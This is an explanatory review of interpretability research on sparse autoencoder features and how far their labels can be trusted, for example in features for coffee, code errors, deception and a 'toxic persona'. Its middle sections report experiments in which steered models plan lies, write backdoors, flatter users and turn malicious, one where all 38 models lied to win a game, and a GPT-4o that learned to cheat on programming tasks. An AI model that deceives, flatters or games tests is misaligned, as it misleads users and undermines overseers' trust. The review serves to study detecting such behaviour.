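Like Templeton and colleagues with their successes, Ronge and colleagues chose which failures to report. They say that they lacked the resources for a representative study, and that even a few easily found failures are worrying if people want to rely on these methods for safety. Their examples are a good reason to check a label before relying on it, but they don't show what proportion of labels are wrong. They also studied Llama 3.1 8B rather than Sonnet, using SAEs with about a thousandth as many features per layer as Anthropic's largest. A smaller SAE might combine meanings that a larger one would separate. The failures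 they found are therefore more relevant to automatic labels in general than to a feature that Anthropic's researchers had examined individually.

### Five coffee features in one layer

Even when a label is roughly right, a researcher may not be able to tell from it which feature to use. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across Llama's 32 layers whose labels mention coffee, including five in layer 18. For each of these five, they chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label well, such as "WiFi" for café culture. They divided each feature's activations by its maximum and added them up over each list. If the labels distinguish the features, the feature each list was written for should have the highest total on that list.

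| Label the words were chosen to fit | Score of the feature with that label | Highest score of the other four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 1.81 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 2.50 |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 |

Only two of the five lists did, compared with an average of one from guessing, so the labels barely helped to tell these features apart. Some of the labels are so similar that a person might struggle to word them differently. The mistakes could come from vague labels or from features that overlap.

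The test was also unfair to the drinks feature, which depends on context. It doesn't fire on the word "coffee" alone, but it does fire after phrases like "cup of" and "drank". A list of isolated words would therefore miss most of what it does. "Something to drink" might be a better label, although the feature also fires in "cup of poison".

Context affected other features in more sensible ways. One feature, labelled for coffee's origins and effects, fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Feature 18/9463 fired on coffee words in any context, even when surrounded by nonsense. The labels of these features all mention coffee but don't indicate how much each feature depends on the surrounding words.

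The researchers also found features that fired on almost every token. One was labelled as being about climate change but was active on 96.67% of tokens. Very few tokens in ordinary text are about climate change, so almost all of its firings must be irrelevant to the label. Aizi found the same problem with the bridge feature, but it was much less extreme. Other features fired far more strongly on the special marker at the start of a text than on any ordinary word. Several of these could still steer the model towards their labelled topics, though somewhat erratically.

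### Small changes in steering strength

Even a sensible label did not always predict what steering would do. The researchers raised a tennis feature while the model completed "My favorite sport is". The model chose baseball without steering, soccer at a coefficient of 1, and tennis at 2. With a feature for coffee's effects on health, it chose coffee at a coefficient of 5, but at 6 and 8 it chose hot tea and mentioned coffee only afterwards. Its grammar also began to break down at 8. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and higher coefficients did not produce a pigeon.

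Some of this could be chance, because the model chose its words partly at random and the published comparisons show one output for each strength. If baseball and soccer were almost equally likely to begin with, a small push in any direction could have changed the answer. The researchers fixed the random seed, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't show how often each answer would occur with other seeds. The robin is less likely to be chance, since the model gave that answer at three different strengths.

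Testing how reliable steering is would require generating many answers at each strength and comparing them with answers after equally large pushes in random directions. Ronge and colleagues argue that safety research should focus more on such measurements of how features affect the output, and less on what their labels suggest. They compare this with drug testing, where doctors need good evidence of benefits and side effects even if nobody fully understands how the drug works.

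## Features labelled as code errors, deception and toxic personas

"Deception" is a less precise label for a feature than "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge". A deception feature might fire when a model reads about a liar, when a user lies to the model, or when the model itself says something false. Such labels matter more for safety, but most of the evidence for them comes from top-activating examples and steering. Steering these features often changes the output in line with their labels, although tests of when they fire have given more mixed results.

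### A feature for errors in code

Templeton and colleagues studied feature 1M/1013764, from the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE with about 1 million features. They began with a short Python function containing a variable misspelled as "rihgt", which made the feature fire almost continuously. They then tried to rule out simpler labels. The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on typos in English prose, so it isn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and invalid function inputs, which are errors without any typo.

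This is a stronger test than reading top examples, because each new input could have shown that the label was wrong. But the researchers tried only a handful of inputs, and another label might fit them just as well. Most of the top examples in the paper are code that would crash or raise an error, and some of it seems to fail on purpose, such as a function called "thisFunctionCrashes". The feature might represent code that will fail rather than code that contains a mistake. Testing it on a program that runs normally but gives the wrong answer would help to distinguish these possibilities. The researchers also said they had not shown that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many other features represent particular kinds.

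Steering had the expected effects in both directions. When the researchers gave Sonnet correct code and forced the feature to a high value, the model invented an error message. When they gave it code with a bug and forced the feature to a large negative value, it predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. In one case, they also ended the prompt with ">>>", which indicates a new line of code, and the model rewrote the code without the bug. They warned that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

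### Predicting wrong answers in Gemma 2

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a related test on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. They used a set of 1,000 Python problems and counted an answer as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. They looked for SAE features whose strength just before the model's answer predicted whether that answer would be wrong. Anthropic's feature, by contrast, responds to errors in code that the model is reading.

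The best feature for predicting wrong answers caught 98.5% of them, and 70.3% of the answers it flagged were wrong (its precision), which gives an F1 score of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable, but the score may mostly reflect how often the model was wrong. If 70% of the model's answers were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would also have an F1 score of about 0.82. The AUROC is more informative because it does not depend on the share of wrong answers. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher activation than a random correct one, and it was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

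The researchers chose separate features for steering, based on the difference between how often they fired before correct answers and before wrong ones. Raising the "correct" feature fixed 4.04% of wrong answers but broke 14.66% of correct ones. Raising the "incorrect" feature made the model repeat the digit 8, and the tokens this feature promoted most were variations of "eight". Although this feature fired more often before wrong answers, it clearly didn't represent incorrect code.

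Removing the "correct" feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of correct answers, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The model then often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so it may need this direction to write any code, not just correct code. These results don't contradict the label of Anthropic's feature, which comes from a different model and was tested differently, but they do show how easily a feature can correlate with correctness without representing it.

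### Deception, flattery and power-seeking

Templeton and colleagues also listed many features they thought might be relevant to safety. Some seem to represent more than particular words. A feature for backdoors in code, for example, also fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Steering the model with this feature made it write a backdoor.

The features for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking had similar support. The top examples for "sycophantic praise" include someone telling a master that his wisdom is unquestionable. Sonnet lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" when this feature was set to five times its maximum activation. When a secrecy feature was set to five times its maximum, Sonnet used its scratchpad to plan a lie to the user. Other features had labels such as "biding time" and "treacherous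 turns", and their top examples mostly described people or companies hiding their intentions.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. The model can't do this, but it normally claims that it has. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the false answer. When the researchers set that feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and said it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The researchers presented this as a case study, and it used a single simple prompt.

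"Scaling Monosemanticity" warned readers not to infer too much from features such as those for deception, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". A model needs some representation of deception to follow the plot of a crime novel. When the researchers asked Sonnet about itself, features for destructive AI and for ghosts became active. They noted that a model might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its training had made it harmless.

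Steering doesn't resolve this either, because it shows only that a feature can cause deceptive text when researchers force it far above its normal range, not that the feature is active when the model lies without steering. The SAE's training data also contained no conversations in Sonnet's chat format, so the top examples come from other kinds of text. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety.

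### Deception features while a model lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled for deception are active when a model lies. They gave models an invented transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads one of two parties. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

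They then examined SAE features in a Gemma model, using labels written by another language model. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the features they expected to activate, labelled for secrecy in interactions, did so reliably.

Steering also failed when the researchers tried more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, using SAEs from the company Goodfire. In one version of the game, the model was the leader of the Slugs, and it kept claiming to be a Snail even when they turned these features down as far as possible. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Such direct comparisons between abstract and concrete labels are rare.

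The experiments were small, with between 2 and 30 trials per model in the game, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary. The labels may also be accurate if the features detect text *about* deception. Such a feature need not fire on "I am a Snail", which doesn't describe deception, so it could be labelled correctly and still be useless as a lie detector. Lying is also an ordinary move in this kind of game, so the model might represent it differently from deceiving a user.

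*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gives some evidence for the labels. It also used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B, including one with a label that DeLeeuw and colleagues had tested, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In each trial, the researchers adjusted two to four deception-related features together. The model scored 0.44 on a truthfulness benchmark when they suppressed the features and 0.20 when they amplified them. The features therefore seem to affect truthfulness, though the gap alone doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less so.

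The accuracy of these labels can matter a lot when interpreting experiments. In the same paper, suppressing the features made the model claim to be conscious almost every time under certain prompts, while amplifying them largely stopped such claims. Someone might take this as a sign that the model's denials of consciousness are insincere if the features represent its own dishonesty, but not if they represent fictional role-play or a style of writing.

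### When a simple cue stands in for a concept

Another problem is that abstract concepts often appear alongside particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied what researchers often call "reasoning features", which fire more strongly on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. But reasoning tends to contain words like "wait" and "therefore".

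They took the 100 best candidate reasoning features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This made between 45% and 90% of the candidates fire noticeably more, depending on the combination. In their main experiments, they tested 248 of the features that had not responded to the inserted words. A language model guessed what each feature detected and tried to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that barely activated it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a worked solution.

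The way SAEs learn may contribute to this. Ma and colleagues use a simplified model in which reasoning has a constant part, such as a common word, and a part that varies with the wording and the problem. Suppose the constant part is one direction with strength 1, and the varying part is 100 directions with strength 0.1 each. The two parts are equally large overall, because $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. If all the directions are at right angles and the SAE has a feature for each, the strength $z_i$ that minimises its error plus the penalty is

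$$z_i = \max\left(h_i - \frac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the true strength and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the feature for the common word keeps a strength of 0.9, and the other 100 drop to zero. The SAE preserves the cue and loses the rest.

Real SAEs are more complicated, and the researchers offer this as motivation for their tests, not as proof. Their standard is also very strict. A determined search for counterexamples might disprove many concrete labels too, and the main experiments did not include concrete features, such as one for a famous landmark, for comparison. The results also don't rule out that a model represents reasoning with many features together. But they are a good reason to doubt an abstract label supported only by the feature firing more on one kind of text than another.

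Of the features in this section, Anthropic's code error feature is probably the best protected against this mistake, because the researchers tested it on different programming languages and types of error. They did not report similar checks for the deception features.

### Features that disappear from the list

Safety researchers also need to know whether an SAE will find the features they care about. Aizi, who had criticised the label of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, compared the published lists of safety-relevant features from two of Anthropic's SAEs. He found that only seven of 22 features from the 1-million-feature SAE had a related feature on the list for the 34-million-feature SAE. He concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features, and that finding an important one might depend on chance, such as the random values at the start of training.

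A commenter replied that the lists were probably not exhaustive, and estimated an 80% chance that the larger SAE had matches for at least some of the missing features. Aizi found this plausible, but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the features it listed. Templeton and colleagues had found most features by writing prompts about a topic and seeing which features fired, so the lists partly reflect what they looked for. A feature can also split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as their "San Francisco" feature did when it split into eleven.

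The tally is therefore weak evidence that features disappear. Aizi's broader worry has better support elsewhere in the paper. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. A feature for a rare kind of deception could be missing in the same way.

### Demonstrations and competitive tools

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made ten predictions about Anthropic's paper before it came out and judged that it had achieved only the first three. He praised its experiments but thought it presented selected demonstrations and did not show that SAEs could compete with existing methods on practical tasks. He also worried that Anthropic's interpretability work might be "safety washing", meaning it improved the company's reputation for safety more than safety itself.

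One commenter asked why the steering experiments did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that a fair test would start with a list of changes to make to a model and then see whether SAEs could make them, instead of starting with whatever features the researchers had found. He also wanted comparisons with other ways of changing a model, though he accepted that these would be difficult because SAEs need so much computing power up front. Another commenter thought it was valuable just to learn that the method worked on a large model, since independent researchers couldn't run that experiment.

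The paper's small comparison between features and directions calculated from a couple of examples doesn't answer Casper's objection, because Templeton and colleagues chose only features that already steered the model successfully. More recently, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argued that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

OpenAI's best-known feature came from a project closer to what Casper had asked for, because it started with a problem to explain. Earlier research had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to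 find what had changed inside the model.

They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful training, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had increased:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000 features. They then steered the original model with each one and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. They named the strongest one, which ranked tenth by $\Delta_i$, the "toxic persona" feature.

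Its top examples in ordinary text were mostly quotations from morally questionable people, such as captured German airmen joking about the mansions they had shot at. In chat data, they were mostly offensive passages and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When the researchers raised the feature in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Lowering the feature in the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

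Wang and colleagues also tested part of the label on prompts they had not selected for activating the feature. They collected 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 harmless prompts, and had a language model identify the jailbreaks that describe a character for the model to play. The feature's highest activation separated these from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. The second figure is better evidence for the word "persona", since both groups of prompts are meant to make the model misbehave. It could still partly reflect cruder language, if prompts that describe a villain tend to use it.

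The toxic persona feature doesn't explain everything about the misaligned models. Raising it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but did not make its answers less accurate. Accuracy did fall when a feature for sarcasm and satire was raised, and several of the other nine features were also related to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the harmful training strengthens several characters the model had already learned, because imitating them makes the bad advice easier to predict. In support of this, they found that steering the original model with the toxic persona feature lowered its prediction error on every set of bad advice.

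A simpler method could also cause or reduce misalignment, without an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who did this with a direction found by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. OpenAI's researchers found SAEs quicker to work with, but this was their experience rather than a measured comparison.

### A warning sign for one kind of misalignment

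Among models trained on good and bad advice or code, the change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers first appeared when the share of bad data was somewhere between 25% and 75%.

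The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on the main test too, but it was more deceptive than before on other tests. The increase in activity is encouraging because the researchers had not chosen the feature with cheating in mind.

But the feature can miss misalignment with a different cause. Training on human-written data made some models give harmful and slightly incoherent answers, and the feature was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a separate effect, which seems right, but someone monitoring only this feature would probably have overlooked it. They also acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it.

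### Similar features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the analysis on four models with public weights. They ranked features by how much harmful training changed their activity, then used automatically written labels to select 126 that seemed relevant. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when used to steer the models. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training.

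They also steered each model with 50 features chosen at random from those whose activity had changed most. The table shows the highest share of misaligned answers each feature produced without making more than 10% of answers incoherent, averaged over each group.

| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
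| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

So the labels helped find features with the expected effect, unlike most of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons in a similar test. Individual labels were still unreliable, because four out of five of the chosen features did not cause misalignment.

*Reducing* misalignment by changing a feature is weaker evidence for the feature's label. In a Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, raising a feature for "polite uncertainty markers" lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. The feature may just push the model back towards the cautious style of a normal assistant, so this result doesn't show that it represents good values.

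Vetter and colleagues did not test the label of OpenAI's feature, and they list their reliance on automatic labels as a limitation. Two other papers from 2026 also examine the persona explanation without testing that label. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies persona directions before any harmful training and tries to separate persona from style, which earlier studies of activations had found mixed together. The toxic persona feature has the same ambiguity, because fictional villains usually have a recognisable way of speaking. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* considers whether harmful training instead damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its answers when it plays other characters, to see whether the assistant still becomes more like a villain.

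## How typical the showcased units are

Researchers hand-picked nearly every unit described so far. The tests of the Golden Gate Bridge feature show that an SAE can find such a feature, but not how many of its other features are as good. Estimating that number requires a random sample, like the 50 neurons that Goh and colleagues drew from CLIP. Several teams have randomly sampled SAE features, and others have asked how much a feature that looks good reveals about the model it came from.

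### Random features and random neurons

Templeton and colleagues compared random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with random neurons. They first checked whether the features simply duplicated individual neurons. For a random subset of the features in the 1-million-feature SAE, they calculated each feature's correlation with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or less.

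They then read the examples for 50 random features and 50 random neurons. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and seemed much harder to interpret. For a less subjective comparison, they used Claude 3 Opus to calculate automated interpretability scores for 100 of each. The features scored significantly higher on average. Random features also scored higher than random neurons on the four-level rubric they had used for the bridge feature.

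This is better evidence than any showcased feature, because nobody chose these units for their clear meanings. But it only supports a comparison with neurons in language models, which are hard to interpret. Most of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons scored badly, so a feature can be easier to interpret than a typical neuron and still have a poor label. The size of the SAE also matters. Only about 2% of the features in the 1-million-feature SAE never fired when the researchers checked, but most features drawn at random from the 34-million-feature SAE would have no examples to read.

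### Concepts without a feature

A sample of features can't show which concepts the SAE missed, so Templeton and colleagues started with lists of concepts and looked for a feature for each. They gave Sonnet a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet write a label for each. A person then judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists in general did not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just passed.

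Using this method, the researchers found that the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Sonnet could even name dozens of streets in many of them. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because a borough would count as missing if its feature ranked sixth or if the automatic label left out its name. The researchers concluded that the model has many more features than they had found.

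Which concepts get a feature depends mostly on how common they are. The researchers checked 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. An SAE was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly

$$\text{frequency} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of features in use}}$$

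The largest SAE had about 12 million features in use, so a concept that appeared once in every 12 million tokens had about an even chance of having its own feature. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion features in use for the same chance.

The Golden Gate Bridge is presumably far above this threshold, as are most things famous enough to make a good demonstration. Showcased features are therefore likely to come from the part of the model's knowledge that SAEs cover best. An SAE may still capture a concept that has no feature of its own through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

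### Features that miss texts like their own examples

Even if a randomly chosen feature has a clear meaning, it may miss many of the texts it should fire on. Tian and colleagues used generated texts to measure this for thousands of features. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that made the feature fire, including its ten top examples. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten similar texts, and the researchers counted how many made the feature fire.

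The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 1 million features, trained on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24, so a feature's interpretability score is a weak predictor of how much the feature misses.

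Ten texts is a small sample. A feature that really fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so a few of the 82 may have scored low by chance. It would score 0.2 or less fewer than once in 10,000 attempts, so chance can't explain the 23. Eight of the 23 scored zero, but the researchers suspect the test was flawed for three of them. In those three cases, the generated texts began with the words that should have made the feature fire, so there was no context before them.

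Bad generated texts could also make a good feature look unreliable. To check this, annotators compared 62 generated texts that a feature had missed with some of that feature's real examples. They also judged 24 further real examples and 16 texts written for unrelated features, without knowing which texts were which. They called 79% of the missed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the further real examples, and called only one missed text unrelated. So most of the texts the features missed were ones a person would expect them to detect.

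Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features averaged 0.92 to 0.94, while those with about 1 million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend in seven SAE designs on two models. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. It may not be the only cause, because sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which greatly reduce absorption.

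These averages probably make the SAEs look better than they are, because the researchers had to leave out most of the features in the largest ones. They dropped features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often failed to fire on their own examples after the researchers had cut these to about ten tokens on either side. In the main test, this left 2,061 of 10,000 features. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, the check on shortened examples excluded 51% of features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest.

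Some of the excluded features may work well but need more context than a short extract provides, and others may be unreliable. In a separate collection of smaller SAEs, the same check removed 36% of features and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98, so the average depends heavily on which features are included. The results describe fairly common features that need little context, and we know much less about the rest.

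### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If SAEs find the features that a model uses, the seed should hardly affect which features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs with different seeds on the same activations in the same order.

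The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so the researchers had to match the features of one SAE to those of the other. They used an algorithm that pairs features so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. The researchers called a feature "shared" if both directions led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

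Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Shared features tended to be easier to interpret, but many unshared features had good labels too. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature that the algorithm matched it with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Two teams could therefore study the same model, showcase different features, and both have good evidence for their labels. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful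 way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

Their percentages depend heavily on the type of SAE. They mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on feature strengths, the design Anthropic used for Sonnet, shared a larger fraction of their features across seeds. Earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller SAEs of that kind found that over 90% of features were shared. However, larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction, and Anthropic's largest had 34 million features, so it is hard to guess the figure for Sonnet.

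### What the unstable features have in common

A much larger experiment makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature in one SAE had a similar feature in about 75% of the other 95. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, because the model was different and the test required only the decoder directions to match.

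About 52% of the features were "stable", with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", with a match in at most 5%. Removing the stable features made the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much worse. Removing unstable features had a much smaller effect, even though the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their firing less often. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to fragments of words than stable ones. The term "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

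With longer training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but the one closest in sparsity to the main TopK SAE explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features rarely reappeared individually but, as a group, occupied much the same region of the activation space in every SAE. To see how this could happen, the researchers generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features unrestricted directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. There are many reasonable ways to divide a plane into a few directions, and each seed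 led to a different one.

The same may be true of the continuous loop of curve orientations that Fel and colleagues described in InceptionV1, since nothing in the network determines where an SAE should divide it. A showcased feature from such a loop may respond exactly as its label predicts and still be an arbitrary part of a larger structure. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

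The best-known features are probably more reproducible than most. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature had a closer match in a second model than the typical feature in the same SAE. This fits the other evidence that SAEs cover common concepts best.

### Features from a network with random weights

Another way to judge a method is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The random copies can't do anything useful with language, so SAEs trained on them should not produce learned features.

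The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model labelled each feature, and the test measured how well the same model could then use the label to recognise the tokens on which the feature fired. In many cases, especially in the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The test could still detect failure, since scores dropped almost to chance in a control where the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

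The control gives a clue to what happened. In the random networks, each token still had a consistent input, so the SAE could find features for individual tokens. Suppose the input is a sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ with strengths $z_j$, only a few of which are above zero. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = W\sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j = \sum_j z_j\,(W\mathbf{d}_j)$$

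The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same, so an SAE can still separate them. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps. In small experiments, the researchers found that random networks with such a step kept this structure and perhaps strengthened it, but they did not establish which explanation applies to the full models.

One feature from a random network fired on "Stark" in the name of a Mississippi town, the name of a lighting company and "Tony Stark". Its automatic label wrongly said it was about people or things with authority over something. By contrast, a feature from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic agencies. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models, but not in the random networks.

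Heap and colleagues show that a feature can score highly when it reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. Misleading scores are a much bigger problem for an average over thousands of automatically labelled features than for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because there is no reason to expect a network with random weights to represent an English phrase, a Greek sentence and a photograph of the same bridge in the same direction.

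Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that almost none of the features were stable across seeds, even though their automatic labels could still score well. Reappearing with a new seed therefore seems to be a better sign that a feature reflects something the model learned than having a high label score.

### Random directions inside the SAE

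Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, they fixed the decoder's feature directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions, which determine what makes each feature fire. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder directions move but kept their similarity to the random starting values at or above 0.8.

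On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs performed surprisingly close to normal ones. The paper reports that they scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.69 for detecting concepts such as a person's profession with a single feature, compared with 0.72. On a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

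Much of this depends on the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction at right angles to it:

$$\mathbf{v} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}, \qquad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t} = 0.6$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{t}$ is the direction for a concept. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can learn a lot. The fully frozen versions did worse. An SAE with either the encoder or the decoder frozen explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE, and only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7.

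Even so, how well these versions did is worrying. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by luck, and a test that scores only the best match will count it as a success. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They suggest that new designs should have to clearly outperform the frozen versions.

### SAE features against simple baselines

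If typical features represent concepts well, they should be useful for detecting those concepts and for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. It sampled the concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it, and the benchmark is a fairly direct test of typical labels.

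For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that included it. The training set had 144 texts, half with the concept and half without. The detection tests also included harder texts that used a related word in a different sense. One competing method, which Templeton and colleagues had tried, simply uses the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept.

In the steering test, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to steer it to include the concept in its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2, separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table shows averages over the four layers.

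| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

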